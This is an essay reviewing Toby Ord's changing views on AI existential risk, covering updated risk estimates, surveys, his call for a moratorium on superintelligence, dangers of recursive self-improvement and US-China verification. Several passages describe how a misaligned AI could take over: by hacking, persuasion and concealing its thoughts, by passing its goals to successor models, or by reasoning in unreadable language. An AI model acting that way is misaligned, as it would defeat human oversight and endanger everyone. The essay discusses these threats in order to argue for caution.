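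Some of the rules have also become less useful because the technology changed. Several apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers now get much of their improvement by running a trained model for longer on each task. A company could do this in private, a million times over, with a model below the threshold. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think these thresholds could overcome the problem, though he allowed that somebody cleverer might find a way.

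Most of the bad changes Ord listed are still bad, and several of the good ones have weakened, so it is odd that the best-known estimate is still one in ten.

### Does one in ten still follow?

In March 2026 Ord published *Broad Timelines* with the research organisation Forethought. The essay is about when AI will transform the world, and it gives readers what they need to redo half of the book's calculation. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

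Ord's main claim is that nobody should be confident about when advanced AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks that anyone who picks a side has to assume that equally well-informed people on the other side see things less clearly, an assumption that will be wrong about half the time. Many of these people are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but gave a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

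Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80 percent interval is 3 to 100 years. Wiblin reports the same median in July.

An 80 percent interval leaves 10 percent on either side, so Ord now thinks there is about a 90 percent chance of transformative AI within a century. In the book, he put the arrival of AI that outperforms people at almost every task at only 50 percent. Suppose that the other half of the calculation, the one in five chance that things go permanently wrong once such AI arrives, has stayed the same:

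0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

For the risk to remain at one in ten, the chance of disaster after arrival must instead have fallen to about 11 percent:

0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Ord has published neither figure. Both are inferences from estimates he made about six years apart, for two different thresholds. But the newer threshold is AI capable of taking over, so the danger once such AI arrives should, if anything, be greater than what Ord had in mind in 2020.

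Ord's comments don't suggest that he has nearly halved his estimate of that danger, from 20 percent to 11. He has given some reasons to think it has fallen, mainly that models understand human values and reason in a language people can read. But he has also said that racing is worse and that agents are back, and he told 80,000 Hours that he was unsure of the overall direction. An AI risk of about 18 percent is the more natural reading of his views. That figure is well within the factor-of-three margin of error he always allowed, and it would raise the book's total risk from one in six to about one in four.

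The book's estimate allowed for a substantial chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century. That now seems much less likely, but even if Ord became certain that it would arrive, the calculated risk would rise only from 18 percent to 20. For any larger change, he would have to revise what he expects to happen after it arrives.

### Other people's estimates

Several people who work on AI safety are more worried than this. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he doesn't claim precision, but thinks a superintelligent system could kill everyone with just four types of skill: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts,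 and planning and coordinating with other agents. AI companies already train for abilities very close to these. Irving's estimate covers only extinction, so his figure for existential catastrophe would have to be at least as high, and probably higher.

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ord gives transformative AI less than even odds of arriving by 2036. Combined with the book's one in five, that puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by then below 10 percent, and this includes outcomes other than extinction. In remarks quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, gave no number but described a danger closer to the one in the book, a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic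 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is impatient with all such figures and suggests that people make up a number because they can't keep track of all the considerations. There is some truth in this. Ord avoided false precision by not giving a new number in 2024, but this also left people quoting the old one.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, for example, became more worried without settling on a position. In early 2025 he argued against Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation that was never released, and he now describes his arguments then as the kind that make better-informed people roll their eyes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers writes that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular view. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute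 for mathematical work on AI safety, because the stakes are so high and he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

Survey results vary widely with who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent. The question wasn't limited to AI, so the results should be compared with Ord's one in six. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and few people choose to work on that subject if they think the danger is tiny.

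Many researchers in the wider field of AI are also worried, but less so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports much lower estimates from a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Those forecasts cover only extinction, and the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT.

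## Is aligned AI a way out? From the book to Ord's call for a moratorium

In 2020 Ord said little about using aligned AI to bring humanity to safety. *The Precipice* mentions that AI might help with other major risks, but its plan for existential security relies on institutions, norms and greater wisdom. When Wiblin and colleagues asked why anyone should expect existential risk to fall, he replied that the moral arguments are strong and that people can take up a new moral concern within a generation. He gave environmentalism as one example and didn't mention AI.

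Ord did describe one hopeful kind of AI in that interview, a system that only answers questions and that nobody could or would turn into an agent. It might be very intelligent without resembling a rival species. But if it chose its answers to score well for accuracy, it would still be pursuing a goal, and many of the problems with agents would remain. Ord would prefer a system that gives an answer because it is true.

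Language models made this hope more realistic for a while. In his 2024 talk, Ord suggested that the first labs to reach AGI might build an aligned version that isn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe. He suggested that governments might instead outlaw advanced AI agents while letting people keep the benefits of other systems. Companies have since built agents without waiting for such help. A ban on the most advanced agents is still possible, and Ord has moved towards supporting something like it.

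### Would aligned AGI replace the long reflection?

In *AMA*, a forum thread from March 2020, Gertler invited readers to ask Ord questions about the book. One reader objected that the long reflection makes sense only if nobody builds an aligned AGI. The reader argued that people with such an AI could finish their thinking quickly, and that they would need to have done most of it before building the AI, because they have to align it with something. The reader had found no explanation in the book of how the long reflection fits with aligned AGI.

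The point about speed is only partly right. An AI could work through arguments very fast, but Ord's reflection is a public conversation, and billions of people can't change their minds that quickly. Some versions of the idea already allow for help with the thinking. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes the Global Priorities Institute's description of a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years, "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability".

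The point about order is harder to answer. Builders might avoid settling most moral questions by making an AI that follows instructions, but they would still have to decide whose instructions it follows, and that decision may be irreversible.

Ord's more recent position deals with this by moving part of the reflection ahead of the technology that might cut it short. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the full version of his July 2026 interview, he said that people all over the world should discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone builds it. Building it could leave every future generation under the control of such systems. People would therefore have to start reflecting while they are still on the precipice.

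### Four dangers of self-improving AI

Much of the July interview is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. In Yudkowsky's early version, a program rewrites its own code perhaps a thousand times in a day while people can only watch. About 15 years ago, Ord noticed that much of the danger in Yudkowsky's scenario came from this loop. He wondered whether there should be a moratorium on it, but it was hard to interest anyone in banning something that nobody could do at the time.

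The labs are now attempting a more gradual approach, in which thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that do a growing share of the coding. Ord thinks this is somewhat safer, because people can see what is happening and correct it, but he still sees four dangers.

- **Safety falls behind.** AI may speed up work on capabilities more than it speeds up alignment research or governance. People would then reach each new level of capability less prepared for it.
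- **Misalignment spreads.** If a misaligned model helps to design its successor, it has a reason to pass on its own goals. One bad model could corrupt all the later ones.
- **Society gets no practice.** There were slow cars, and few of them, before there were fast cars everywhere. If AI made five years of progress in one, people would miss the smaller disasters that might have taught them to regulate it.
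- **The leader gets too far ahead.** A lab with a one-year lead could soon be five years ahead by the old measure. That encourages racing and concentrates power in whoever gets there first.

Ord suggests these dangers may need different remedies. A limit on how much capabilities can rise each year would help with three of them, but a misaligned model could corrupt its successor even if progress were slow. Human supervisors might catch this, though Ord isn't sure they would, and supervision wouldn't stop one lab from getting far ahead.

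Ord thinks a full intelligence explosion, in which this loop raises AI's abilities far beyond ours, is credible but unlikely. AI research involves more than programming, so even instant programming might not bring transformative AI much closer. Somebody still has to work out which changes to the basic design would solve the remaining problems, and in July he saw little evidence that AI could do that. Progress might also level off before it accelerated. He cited his colleague Tom Davidson, whose best guess is that AI will make roughly five years of progress in one year and then slow down.

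Evidence published since the interview makes an explosion somewhat more plausible. On November 20, 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, that length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

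Ord had already granted that AI could greatly speed up coding. The improvement on tasks that are hard to score fits less well with his view that the big leaps come where a system can check its own answers. None of this shows that AI can invent a new basic design. But Ord accepts that growth could be explosive if AI research needs only a long series of small improvements, and METR's results on optimisation tasks suggest that models are getting good at making them. His case for a moratorium doesn't require an explosion, because five years of progress in one year would be enough to cause all four problems.

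### Why a moratorium and not a pause

Ord would accept some further progress towards AGI and perhaps beyond it, but he doubts that we should want superintelligence for the foreseeable future. He calls for a moratorium, which stays until society decides to lift it, rather than a pause, which ends by default and so implies that people do want superintelligence, only a little later. He compares a moratorium to deciding not to go skydiving. You don't have to set a date for a jump, though your child might later persuade you, with good evidence, that skydiving is fine.

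Ord signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the pause should last until humanity was putting in an effort that matched the stakes, even if that took more than six months. The letter drew on the Asilomar principles, which Ord, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all signed earlier. One of the principles calls for planning for advanced AI and managing it with care in proportion to its importance. Ord points out that the labs' alignment teams in 2023 had about ten people each. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

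In 2025 Ord signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. His own conditions are similar. He wants evidence of safety that meets the ordinary standards for imposing large risks on strangers, but he gives no full checklist because people may not yet know what should be on it. For legitimacy, he wants at least half of the people on Earth to think that going ahead is a good idea.

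The safety condition is reasonable, and nobody currently meets it. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. He also thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, while Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038.

The legitimacy condition is more debatable, since refusing to build superintelligence also affects everyone, including people dying of diseases it might cure. So Ord needs a reason to treat not building as the default. The best one is that building it may be irreversible, while waiting leaves the option to build it later.

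Ord says he doesn't know where to draw the line. It could be a ceiling on capabilities, a yearly limit on the speed of progress, or a cap on how much computing power labs may use to automate AI research. Five judges could settle hard cases by majority vote. He generally likes limits on computing power because inspectors can check them, even though limits on training now leave a gap.

A much narrower ban might come first. Ord wants labs to agree not to develop methods that would stop models from reasoning in readable English. He thinks a researcher who published such a method, if it also made AI much more capable, might have done the most harmful research in history. A lab could also make the weaker promise not to be the first to use one. Ord puts a lot of faith in norms. Around 1900, many intellectuals expected people to redesign their descendants as soon as they could, yet today almost nobody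 tries to, mostly because people think it's wrong. Ord has been looking for other such lessons, and discusses scientific moratoria in Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents, and moratoria*. The comparison is encouraging, but AI labs that hold back could lose their main market to rivals, a pressure that companies refusing to clone people don't face.

### Could the United States and China agree?

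In 2020 Ord advised against trying to slow technology down in general, because other countries would move ahead. A moratorium on superintelligence faces the same problem, so it would need an agreement between the United States and China. He thinks such an agreement is quite credible in the long run, because both governments will want it once they believe that superintelligence could kill their own people.

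Ord expects them to come to believe this without much foresight. Early in the Covid pandemic, he studied the case numbers and cancelled his American book tour. Two weeks later, anyone could see that he had to. If AI improves gradually, its dangers should become just as obvious. But Ord admits that self-improvement could make progress too sudden for this, so his argument is weakest for sudden progress, the case in which a treaty would matter most.

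He also argues that racing to superintelligence is a worse strategy than its supporters think. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes how the United States might keep its lead and gain a decisive advantage over China. Ord replies that if American AI were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong incentive to threaten nuclear war before that happened. The Soviet Union had a similar incentive when President Reagan planned a shield against its missiles. Ord compares the plan to moving your queen to a square where your opponent can take it and hoping they don't notice. The plan is also public, and Ord has heard that the essay has five Chinese translations.

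Each country would also need to check that the other was keeping its word. During the Cold War, the superpowers reduced their bomber fleets by sawing planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the United States and China could each bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test the other side's chips, and then either destroy them all or give them to an international organisation for humanitarian work.

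The swap wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose one country had ten million chips and the other had two million. Destroying a million each would increase the larger country's advantage from 5:1 to 9:1. Proportional cuts would require each side to know how many chips the other had, which is the problem the swap was meant to avoid. The swap also wouldn't show what either country was doing with its remaining chips. Chips that report their location would help more. Still, Ord offers the swap as something one person thought of fairly quickly, and he is right that people often dismiss verification after less than a day's thought. Others are working on the wider problem. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report on a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and on how the two countries could agree to slow down.

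Wiblin objected that American negotiators have become deeply cynical about China, and that military officials who hear of a dangerous new technology usually want to get it first. Ord answered that this issue is more than a hundred times as important as anything those negotiators have dealt with. Its importance may not be enough. The superpowers knew that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and they still built tens of thousands of warheads before they began to cut them.

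### How a moratorium could backfire

If a moratorium came too early, people might decide that the fears had been exaggerated, and it would then be harder to impose another when the danger was real. Wiblin thinks a pause in 2023 would have had almost no benefit, because the models were neither dangerous nor much use for safety research. Ord accepts that there could be a backlash, but he thinks a moratorium would probably get easier to keep over time, because people would get used to it and investors would write off their losses. He adds that nobody knows the ideal moment, and that waiting for it could mean acting too late. It might also take a year to get from the first call for a moratorium to imposing one.

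Another worry is that companies would keep making chips during the moratorium. When it ended, they could quickly train much larger models, and many more companies might be just below the limit, ready to race. Ord replies that the ban could extend to the supply chain. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped making them, yearly chip production might stop growing. But the total number of chips would still rise, because existing factories would keep working. A long moratorium would therefore need limits on the chips themselves, or the pressure to end it would grow every year.

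### The case for building it

Nick Bostrom, whose book did much to spread concern about superintelligence, makes the opposing case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without a great medical advance, everyone alive today will die, after about 40 more years on average. If aligned superintelligence could keep them as healthy as young adults, they might live about 1,400 years. On that basis, building it would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for progress in safety, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

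Bostrom and Ord differ mainly in whom they count, and no discovery about AI would settle that difference. Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Ord also counts the generations who would never exist after a catastrophe, and for them a few decades' delay matters very little.

A more modest hope is that less powerful AI could do much of the protective work. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought recommend speeding up AI applications that help people to forecast, to coordinate and to defend against particular risks. Ord's moratorium would allow such tools if its limit wasn't too low, and they might even help verify compliance with the treaty.

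But a ban that nobody ever lifted could keep humanity from achieving most of its potential. Ord can't dismiss this, because he told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that AI successors might count as humanity's heirs if they could achieve one of the best futures open to us. He replies that later generations would be free to lift the moratorium. By his definition, then, the moratorium isn't an existential catastrophe, because it doesn't destroy humanity's potential. He similarly told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity could turn back from a bad path for millions of years but never does, it has failed to achieve its potential but has not suffered a catastrophe.

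The loss could be just as great, whatever we call it. And if Ord is right that people get used to a moratorium, they will also find it harder to end. He sees this as an advantage, but after a few centuries it could become the main problem.

### Build now or wait?

A simple calculation, not Ord's own, illustrates what the choice depends on. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe, the figure behind the book's estimate for AI, and that all other dangers add up to 8.7 percent a century, as in the book's table. Suppose also that aligned AI, if we get it, immediately removes every other danger.

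| Centuries from now | Build now | Never build, other risk stays constant | Never build, other risk halves each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 36.6% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 59.8% | 16.4% |

Building superintelligence more than doubles this century's risk, even with such a generous assumption about what it can do. In reality, the other dangers wouldn't disappear at once. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might need six months to 20 years of experience to do senior jobs well (quoted in Wiblin 2026).

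If the other dangers stay constant, never building AI becomes the riskier choice by the third century. If they halve every century, never building it doesn't become the riskier choice, because the total risk levels off at about 16 percent. So the long-run case for aligned AI as a way out depends on whether people can reach existential security without it.

Delaying AI for a while is much easier to justify than never building it. A ten-year delay exposes humanity to about 0.9 percent additional risk from other dangers, so it lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk from AI from 20 percent to below about 19.3 percent. A century's delay would have to cut the risk from AI to below about 12.4 percent.

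Delay is much harder to justify if we count only people alive today, as Bostrom does. About 60 million people die each year. If aligned superintelligence would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have to cut the AI risk by about 7 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting. It might well do that if the time went into serious safety research, but probably not if companies only stockpiled chips.
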